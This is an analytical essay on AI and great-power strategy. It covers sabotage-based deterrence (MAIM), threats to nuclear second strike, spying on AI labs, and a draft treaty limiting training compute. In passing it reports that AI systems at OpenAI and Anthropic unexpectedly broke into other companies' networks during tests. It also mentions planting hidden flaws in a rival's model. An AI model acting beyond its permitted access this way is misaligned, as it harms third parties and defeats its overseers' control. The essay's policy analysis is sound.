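Small improvements in accuracy would therefore greatly weaken deterrence if the attacker could be sure of them. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the first state to build a controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks) will dominate its rivals completely, without fear of a second strike. The paper's pessimistic conclusions about the race depend on this assumption.

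Even one surviving missile or submarine matters, because a missile can destroy a city and a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Strategists disagree about whether a partly successful strike would be worth anything. Most academics think it would not, since even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. AI that enabled a state to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal would therefore matter to some leaders, even if some weapons survived.

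An attacker could not know its true odds of success. To be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 99.9%, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can rehearse against an enemy's real forces. The launchers' chances of survival would not be independent either, since one kind of decoy that fooled the AI might save many of them. A president who saw a 10% chance that the enemy had fooled the whole system could not put the odds of success above 90%, however accurate the system appeared to be. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of an operation that involves thousands of uncertain steps and can happen only once.

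Edward Geist, who expects AI to help the side that is hiding, makes a stronger argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon, Geist argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no feasible computer could do it. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim. An intractable problem can still have good approximate solutions, although these are of limited use to an attacker who must find every submarine.

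Geist's argument about deception seems stronger to me than his argument about computation, because the defender only has to create doubt. An article in War on the Rocks describes "fog of war machines", automated systems for planning deceptions. A state could even add the flaws typical of fake signals to its genuine ones, so that its opponent had no clean examples for learning to tell them apart. The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines. A large lead in AI might help the attacker detect some of these deceptions, but the attacker would have difficulty knowing whether it had detected them all.

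### The case that a lead would be decisive

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about their paper, Hendrycks and his co-authors call undermining mutual assured destruction "a high bar", but they think superintelligence might clear it by developing one of several "superweapons". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his prediction that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and his view that a lead of a few months might be enough.

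These arguments rely partly on inventions that nobody can yet describe. Fearon objects that assuming AI may do anything the laws of physics allow leaves no way to choose a sensible policy. For example, AI that could brainwash the people in a nuclear chain of command would get around the protection of a disconnected network, but a country facing such AI would have worse problems than losing its deterrent. His objection is a fair criticism of how people argue, but it does not show that such inventions are impossible.

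Pimpale's argument is easier to test because it mostly involves known technology becoming cheaper. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. He supposes that a missile might now cost $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it $10 million, which gives the side building missiles a financial advantage. If interceptors cost $100,000, the side building defences would have the advantage.

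But that example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would only make them cost the same as missiles, before counting decoys. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so eliminating both would reduce costs by a factor of two or three. Larger savings would have to come from production and components, where he finds room for them. Some satellite instruments, for example, sell for over $100,000 although their parts may cost only a few thousand. A state that AI had made much richer might also be willing to spend more on interceptors than its rival spends on missiles.

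A leading state might instead work around its rival's nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how it could press a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war, while its AI-driven growth and propaganda weakened the rival. The essay predicts that this would eventually work against states with little AI of their own, including Russia, but that the United States would probably fail against China, which could use its own AI to protect its deterrent. MAIM is mainly about the United States and China, so it relies most on the case for a decisive advantage between those two states, where that case is weakest unless one falls far behind.

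### Gradual or sudden change

How far behind a state can fall depends partly on the pace of change. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps". He expects it to arrive earlier in some fields than in others, and many discoveries to take years to become useful products. If so, no state will suddenly be able to dominate the rest, and its rivals will have time to respond. Mazarr bases an alternative to MAIM on this expectation.

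The main reply is that autonomous AI research could greatly shorten the time those steps take. Delaney agrees with Mazarr that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence, but he thinks the size of the gap between two countries matters instead, and automated research could widen it quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that this process may already be starting, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to AI engineering.

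Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI made research ten times faster, a rival could make 110 years' worth of ordinary progress in the 11 years it takes to build that first submarine.

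Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous "windows" could open if AI improved faster than a threatened state could adapt. The danger would depend on the method of attack. Filling the ocean with sensors or space with interceptors would take factories and time, and other states would see it happening. But a government could suddenly and secretly get better at analyzing intelligence it already collects. Mobile launchers and command networks therefore seem more exposed to a sudden advance than submarines. Mazarr's argument is stronger for hardware than for software, although armed forces would still need time to test a new system before staking their country's survival on it.

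### Acting on fear

A state may act on its fear of a rival's decisive advantage even if no such advantage is possible. In a simple game in Patell and Guest's appendix, a state prefers a preventive attack once the probability that its rival will dominate it exceeds c/L, where c is the cost of the conflict and L is the loss from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict, even a probability just above 10% is enough. The game assumes that the attack would succeed, which makes attacking look better than it might be in practice.

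A government considering a disarming strike needs to be nearly certain that it will work, so uncertainty can restrain it. The same uncertainty can alarm a rival that fears such a strike and may act on a modest suspicion. Winter-Levy sees a reason for caution on both sides, because leaders know what nuclear war would look like but have only a vague idea of what losing an AI race would mean.

Short of attacking, a frightened state could make its nuclear forces quicker to use. It might plan to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead had landed, or let lower-ranking officers authorise a launch in case an attack cut them off from their leaders. These steps would make retaliation more certain but also make accidental war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the "mere impression" that a rival could locate a state's nuclear forces might undermine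 mutual assured destruction.

Mazarr reports that such fears do not yet seem widespread. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That could change if either government believed the other was close to a breakthrough. Lalwani advises officials to be careful when talking about racing to build a "wonder weapon", because a rival might believe them.

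## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

For MAIM to work, a government has to notice that a rival is nearing superintelligence, be willing to risk a response, and do enough damage that the rival regrets trying. Critics doubted all of this from the start. In March 2025, the month the proposal appeared, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by three RAND researchers (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), warned that the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Others followed with more detailed objections, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered most of them that September. Both sides had to guess at the time how AI research would become automated, but measurements of this were available by late 2026.

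### Defining the red line

MAIM's proponents favour drawing the red line at intelligence recursion. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks wrote that a recursion would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

Abecassis objects that the start of a recursion, when AI begins designing its own successors, is about the last moment when anyone could react. Companies ordinarily use AI agents to write software. If one set the same agents to designing their successors and they worked fast enough, rivals might have only days or weeks before this produced, say, a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that if recursion proved too late a line, the inspections they propose would help states enforce earlier ones.

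A slow recursion, in which AI gradually takes over AI research, poses a different problem because it offers no obvious moment to act. Schelling described a similar problem with a child who is told not to go in the water and wades in so gradually that no single step clearly breaks the rule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Humans were still central to the work, and the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. If these numbers keep climbing, there may never be a week in which research at OpenAI plainly changes from AI-assisted to autonomous.

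Anthropic tried to set a numerical threshold. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the more common name for what Hendrycks calls intelligence recursion.) In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, and it gave METR 11 weeks of access to check. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The best guess is therefore almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, and the range extends well above and below it.

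These investigators had internal test scores and interviews with the people building the models. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less, and a single stolen figure could mislead it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. A spy who obtained only the staff poll would report the more alarming figure. METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a survey of model use provided little information about the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

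The same review faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because a rival that waited for full automation might face the lead it feared before anyone had begun a recursion as Hendrycks defines it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had begun one by that definition in autumn 2026, since human researchers still directed the work.

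Specialists also disagree about how close the line is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counters that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter research tasks than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Analysts in Beijing would have to resolve the same disagreement with less access to the companies' data.

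Governments could instead draw the line at the abilities that make a recursion possible. Abecassis points out that these abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to excel at programming will probably also be useful for AI research, so the line would cover much ordinary development. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training by giving it better tools. He concludes that only a much earlier line, at advanced chips or large concentrations of compute, would be practical to monitor.

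### Whether an ambiguous line can still deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" also work, although nobody can list in advance everything that is unreasonable.

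Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Moscow does not know exactly what a jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. He also thinks China would probably start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, not nuclear strikes on American power plants. Washington could infer from these early attacks what China objected to while there was still time to negotiate.

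Uncertainty about a response can deter. In these examples, though, both sides can tell that something has happened, such as a blackout or a jet crossing a border, and are unsure only how much the other side will tolerate. A government might not know that a rival had begun a recursion, or might mistake ordinary work for one. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, but rival governments have no court they both accept. Ambiguity would probably make a cautious government hesitate to start an openly announced national project to automate AI research. It would do less to restrain a series of steps that each look much like the last.

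Using sabotage as a signal also conflicts with keeping it covert. Unattributed sabotage might still deter, but if engineers mistake an attack for a hardware fault, they can't learn from it which actions provoke sabotage. To send a signal, the saboteur has to let the victim work out that the damage was deliberate and what provoked it, which brings back the danger of retaliation.

### What a foreign government can see

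A government can watch another country's data centres being built, estimate their power supply and track chip purchases. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that these signs are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much. DeepSeek R1 needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models, and its release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

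METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen Arnold's case. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess, Rodriguez reports, was that about 80% came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. An analyst counting chips would have missed the acceleration, and one who tested only the models on sale might have too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, points out that the change of pace becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are added. Anthropic also redacted most of METR's reasoning about the cause, so readers of the public version have to take much of it on trust.

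A rival would therefore have to rely on spies and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would work, because security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. In October 2026 the newsletter *AI #190* reported that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug, a sign that someone is trying. But good access to one company would not be enough. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, many with several sites.

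He expects China to find this easier than the United States does, because American companies are relatively open. The leading Chinese firms publish many of their models, which gives outsiders a good view of the finished product, but they work closely with a state that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. If he is right, mutual deterrence could be lopsided, with Beijing able to see much more of what it is supposed to deter than Washington can.

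A spy who measures a rival's progress can usually copy its methods as well, and the target cannot know which the spy came for. The target would naturally respond by tightening security or planting false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is. Either response would leave the spying state less sure how advanced the project was.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds circular reasoning in the argument that states could obtain them by threatening sabotage. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a recursion it cannot detect, and it would need inspections to detect one. The only way out he sees is to threaten other assets, perhaps ones unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. States would resist this as blackmail, and it seems to have no precedent.

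Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with spies and hackers and adding inspections later, which reduces the circularity but does not remove it. A state with a partial view can threaten what it does see, such as an enormous data centre whose owner refuses to explain it. But companies also have innocent reasons for secrecy, so such threats would fall on harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

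### Acting on false intelligence

Poor information can lead a government to raise a false alarm or miss a real breakthrough. In Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, or they overlook a new model design and fail to respond to a real advance. A government that believed it would lose its independence by missing a breakthrough would accept a high risk of false alarms. Its rival, knowing this, might strike first out of the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

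Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Rehman and colleagues argued that if a state reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could use the superintelligence to block the attack. Mazarr calls this a kind of veto over the other side's strategy. A threatened state would therefore have to act early, when the evidence is weakest.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race for superintelligence, arguing that frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. This is a good answer if governments are already frightened, but Mazarr reports that they mostly expect a gradual contest. If he is right, adopting a doctrine of preparing attacks on each other's data centres could create some of the danger the doctrine is meant to manage.

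*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran in spring 2026. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Officials did not look closely at how the report was produced until shortly before the planned boarding,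 when aircraft were already in the air.

The evidence for this is limited. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and other outlets, such as The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), cite CNN. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, only two of the four said that armed personnel were preparing to board. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the flawed intelligence report "almost started a war", but boarding the ship might not have led to one. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the episode as a more concrete danger than the rogue AI that preoccupies the technology industry.

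If the account is accurate, officials caught the error, though very late. A similar error about an AI project might be harder to catch. Intelligence agencies have decades of experience with nuclear components, and a boarding party could have opened the containers. Nobody has comparable experience of recognising an intelligence recursion, and an attacker who disabled a data centre with a cyberattack might never learn what had been running there.

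### Whether sabotage would stop a project or delay it

Abecassis doubts that a government's attack, even one based on correct intelligence, could do more than slow the project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved copy. Malware that damages hardware would have to work on different kinds of equipment run by different organisations, and the operators could switch off the power before it spread everywhere. Even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of the centrifuges it could reach.

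Physical attacks would have to hit many targets. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could rebuild destroyed data centres or move training to other sites. Developers are also learning to spread training over several locations, which would leave no single site worth destroying.

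In exercises Abecassis has seen, where participants play governments and companies, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects, but he had yet to see a team halt AI development, even with unrestricted hacking or physical strikes. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on the organisers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

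Proponents think that critics overestimate how robust these projects are, because a saboteur would need to hit only the few data centres large enough to train the most advanced models. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider the supply of advanced AI hardware so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Delaney suggests that China could make the US military unsure whether to trust its own AI without destroying anything, by planting hidden flaws in an American model or merely claiming to have done so. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that stealing a model is also a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

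These methods differ greatly in how long their effects would last. Theft helps only until the leader builds something better. Blocking the supply of chips would slow future growth but leave existing data centres running. Delaney thinks nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years. The more completely an attack would stop a project, the less credible the threat of it generally is.

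### How AI affects cyberattack and defence

By 2026 AI was quickly changing cyberattack, the form of sabotage that matters most to MAIM. According to Biddle, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their systems had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. *AI #190* describes a group that used ChatGPT to develop a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty for it. *AI #197*, a December issue of the same newsletter, reports that US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight large technology companies were also urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

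Such advances make sabotage more plausible than it was when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote. An attacker needs only one way in, and a data centre depends on power companies and suppliers that may be slow to repair their software. But a data centre's owner can use AI to search for the same flaws and fix them first. Wildeford and Delaney expect that large advances on either side could change how easy it is to steal a model.

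The credibility of the threat may also change as one country pulls ahead. The state that is falling behind has the strongest motive for sabotage, but it would be attacking a rival with better AI for defence. Its threat would therefore be most credible while the two were nearly level, and least credible once the rival's lead had become alarming. This gives the weaker state a reason to gain access to its rival's systems early, in peacetime, and the stronger state a reason to treat any intrusion it finds as preparation for an attack.

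### Whether a government would carry out the threat

A government able to sabotage a rival's AI projects might still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that US nuclear policy, as set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Washington could encourage this conclusion by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

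This is much the same American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as proof that ambiguous lines can deter. If it has helped keep rivals from attacking the power grid, it should also make them hesitate before attacking a data centre's power supply. The example supports deterrence in general, but in a dispute over AI the threat would help the state that MAIM is supposed to restrain.

Abecassis allows that an escalation ladder could help, because a government can show its resolve gradually, and each small attack it carries out makes its next threat easier to believe. Delaney thinks this would help China in particular, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and American officials might assume it was bluffing again. Politics could still harden the American response. A president who slowed AI development after a Chinese threat would look as if he had given in to blackmail,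 though he might avoid this by citing American worries about safety.

Private companies do most AI development, which also complicates deterrence. A threat to the US government affects OpenAI or Anthropic only if the government is willing to restrain them. Abecassis worries that the government might let the companies continue because it feared that any intervention would end the country's chance of winning.

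### How reliable sabotage would have to be

Whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state depends heavily on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose winning the race is worth G to a state, failing costs it L compared with never having tried, and sabotage defeats its project with probability q. On average, racing is worth (1 − q)G − qL. The state does better to hold back only if this is negative, which requires q to be greater than G/(G + L). With G set at 100, the threshold depends on L as follows.

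| Cost of failure (L) | Sabotage must succeed more often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 20% |

Rehman and colleagues think that L would be close to zero, because a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. This overlooks the money and effort wasted on a sabotaged project, which could be considerable for a trillion-dollar data centre. But if the prize is world domination, even that loss may be small in comparison. A threat aimed only at the project would then have to work more than nine times in ten.

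For this purpose, sabotage works only if the state fails to win the race. If attacks cause serious damage 80% of the time, but the project recovers soon enough to win in half of those cases, q is only 40%, and L would have to be greater than 150 to deter the state. No damage to an AI project could make a state lose one and a half times what it hoped to gain from the project. The deterring state would have to threaten something else, such as the rival's economy, its power grid or a wider war.

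Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment to deter strongly enough, which would greatly increase the danger of escalation. The punishment would also have to come before a state gained a decisive strategic advantage, because after that the state would have little reason to fear it.

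Abecassis notes that many leaders are averse to risk and might hold back from a gamble even if its average outcome looked favourable, especially if it could start a war. But leaders who believe they face a crisis sometimes take risks they would normally refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage would slow a rival down even if it failed to deter. This could matter a great deal in a close race. If two states are three months apart, a six-month setback would put the leader behind and give both states time to negotiate.

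The leader, however, may conclude that the saboteur is trying to win. This changes the calculation, which has so far assumed that a state loses nothing by holding back. If the state loses D when it holds back and the rival builds the AI first, then q must be greater than (G + D)/(G + L) for the threat to deter. With G and L both at 100 and D at 50, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. Once D is as large as L, even sabotage that is certain to succeed gives the state no reason to stop.

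For a threat of sabotage to work, the state making it has to convince its rival that it will not race ahead itself. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while expanding its own. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown, although each side would then need a way to check that the other was complying.

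## Agreements to halt AI development, backed by force

A government that expects a rival to deploy very powerful AI within a year or two has three broad options. It can accept the prospect, as the United States accepted the Soviet atomic bomb. It can negotiate an agreement on when and for what purposes the rival will deploy the AI. Or it can threaten sanctions, sabotage or military action. Acceptance leaves the rival free to neglect safety or impose its own values. An agreement is worth little unless each side can check that the other is keeping it. Coercion doesn't require anyone's consent, but it may only delay the rival, and it could start a war.

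MAIM relies mainly on coercion, and inspections would follow if the threat worked. Other proposals start with an agreement to stop developing dangerous AI. They would use force to hold states to it, or pressure to make them sign.

In a 2023 opinion piece in *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement violated it, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Abecassis quotes the piece in his critique of MAIM for MIRI, and says Yudkowsky assumes that governments can detect dangerous progress and that stopping it by force would keep anyone from building AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky's colleagues have since drafted a treaty.

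### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drew up fifteen articles for a treaty led by the United States and China. They start from the claim, made in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had shown over several years that they could solve the problem of aligning AI with human interests.

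The draft has no official standing. Its four authors all work at MIRI, and they call their numerical limits guesses. In a shorter version for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

They want every country to take part, because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers and would act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions.

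The main limits apply to training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The 10^24 limit is below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by then. People could keep using those models, but companies would have to stop training new frontier models as soon as the treaty took effect.

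Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so it would be poorly suited to secretly training a prohibited model.

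Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would prevent training but still allow finished models to run, because training requires chips to exchange far more data.

New chips would be tracked from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts international inspection of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

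The most unusual articles would ban research on much more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

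Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and according to the draft's commentary, a few researchers working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

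### What happens to states that refuse or cheat

A country that stayed out of the agreement could not normally buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members. It could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. The draft treats legal access to chips as a reason to join. If a non-member began dangerous work, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

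As a last resort, a member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions": sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips, or destroying AI hardware by military force. It could act on credible evidence without the Council's prior approval, though the Council would review the action afterwards. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

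Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think a clear threat deters better and is harder to abuse. The stopping conditions also provide the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needed. The draft describes these actions as pre-emptive self-defence, but many would be preventive in the sense used here, because a prohibited training run might still be years away from superintelligence.

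Members suspected of cheating would face a faster version of existing arms control procedures. They would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council then ordered an inspection, they would have to open the site within 24 hours.

The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal to admit inspectors would look suspicious. But enforcement between the two would ultimately depend on what each could threaten to do to the other. The draft treaty would then work much like MAIM, but with a written red line and better information.

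The withdrawal clause may be even harder for a great power to accept. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms make it difficult to leave the treaty in order to develop AI, but they also give governments a strong reason not to sign it.

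### The advantages and costs of an earlier red line

MAIM's proponents would draw the line at intelligence recursion. The MIRI draft draws it much earlier, at large training runs, undeclared clusters and certain kinds of research. It also counts any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector would have to establish only that a cluster or training run existed, without judging intentions.

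Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Monitoring would therefore work well against a national programme on today's scale but poorly near the 16-chip limit.

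Drawing the line earlier would also give other states more time to respond. If a state broke the limits while still far from superintelligence, others could try sanctions before considering an attack. Gathering the chips in known places would make them easier to disable, which the draft's commentary describes as deterrence by denial.

Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their chips. A state that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry. They chose instead to preserve the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, although this would give other states much less warning of a violation.

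However, an early violation looks less dangerous, which weakens deterrence. A government that might risk war to stop a rival's AI from designing superintelligence would find it much harder to justify bombing a data centre over a model no more capable than one anybody could download in 2025. The draft makes violations easier to recognise, but a rival could still exploit this reluctance by exceeding the limits a little at a time, an approach known as salami tactics.

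Such an agreement would also have much greater economic and political drawbacks than MAIM. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspectors would leak secrets. They admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. They consider having no agreement worse, since a handful of people might then control a superintelligence with little public oversight.

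Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an internationally coordinated halt and high under a regime of threatened sabotage. The comparison favours the halt partly because it assumes the major powers have already agreed to it. Forcing a powerful holdout to comply could be as dangerous as any action taken under MAIM. Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" among the halt's disadvantages, and they call it an incomplete strategy because humanity would still have to decide what to do with the time it gained.

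Whether a halt is worth the economic losses depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to escape human control. People who consider extinction the default outcome will accept large losses to prevent it. Those who think developers will probably keep control have much less reason to give up the next generation of models, and may prefer a limit set closer to recursive self-improvement.

### How better algorithms erode a compute threshold

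A fixed limit on training compute becomes less restrictive every year, because developers learn to get the same result with fewer operations. The MIRI draft relies on an older estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models across many tests and estimates a faster decline, by a factor of about six each year.

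Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today. The table shows how many it would take in later years, and how long the largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft, 16 H100s, would need to perform them at the faster rate.

| Years from now | Operations needed (threefold a year) | Operations needed (sixfold a year) | Time on 16 H100s (sixfold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 200 years |
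| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |

The capability would fall below the draft's 10^24 prohibition threshold after about two years and seven months at the faster rate, or a little over four years at the slower rate. The calculation is rough because a few chips may lack the memory for a very large model, and because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of seven.

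Recent disclosures suggest that the problem is already serious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

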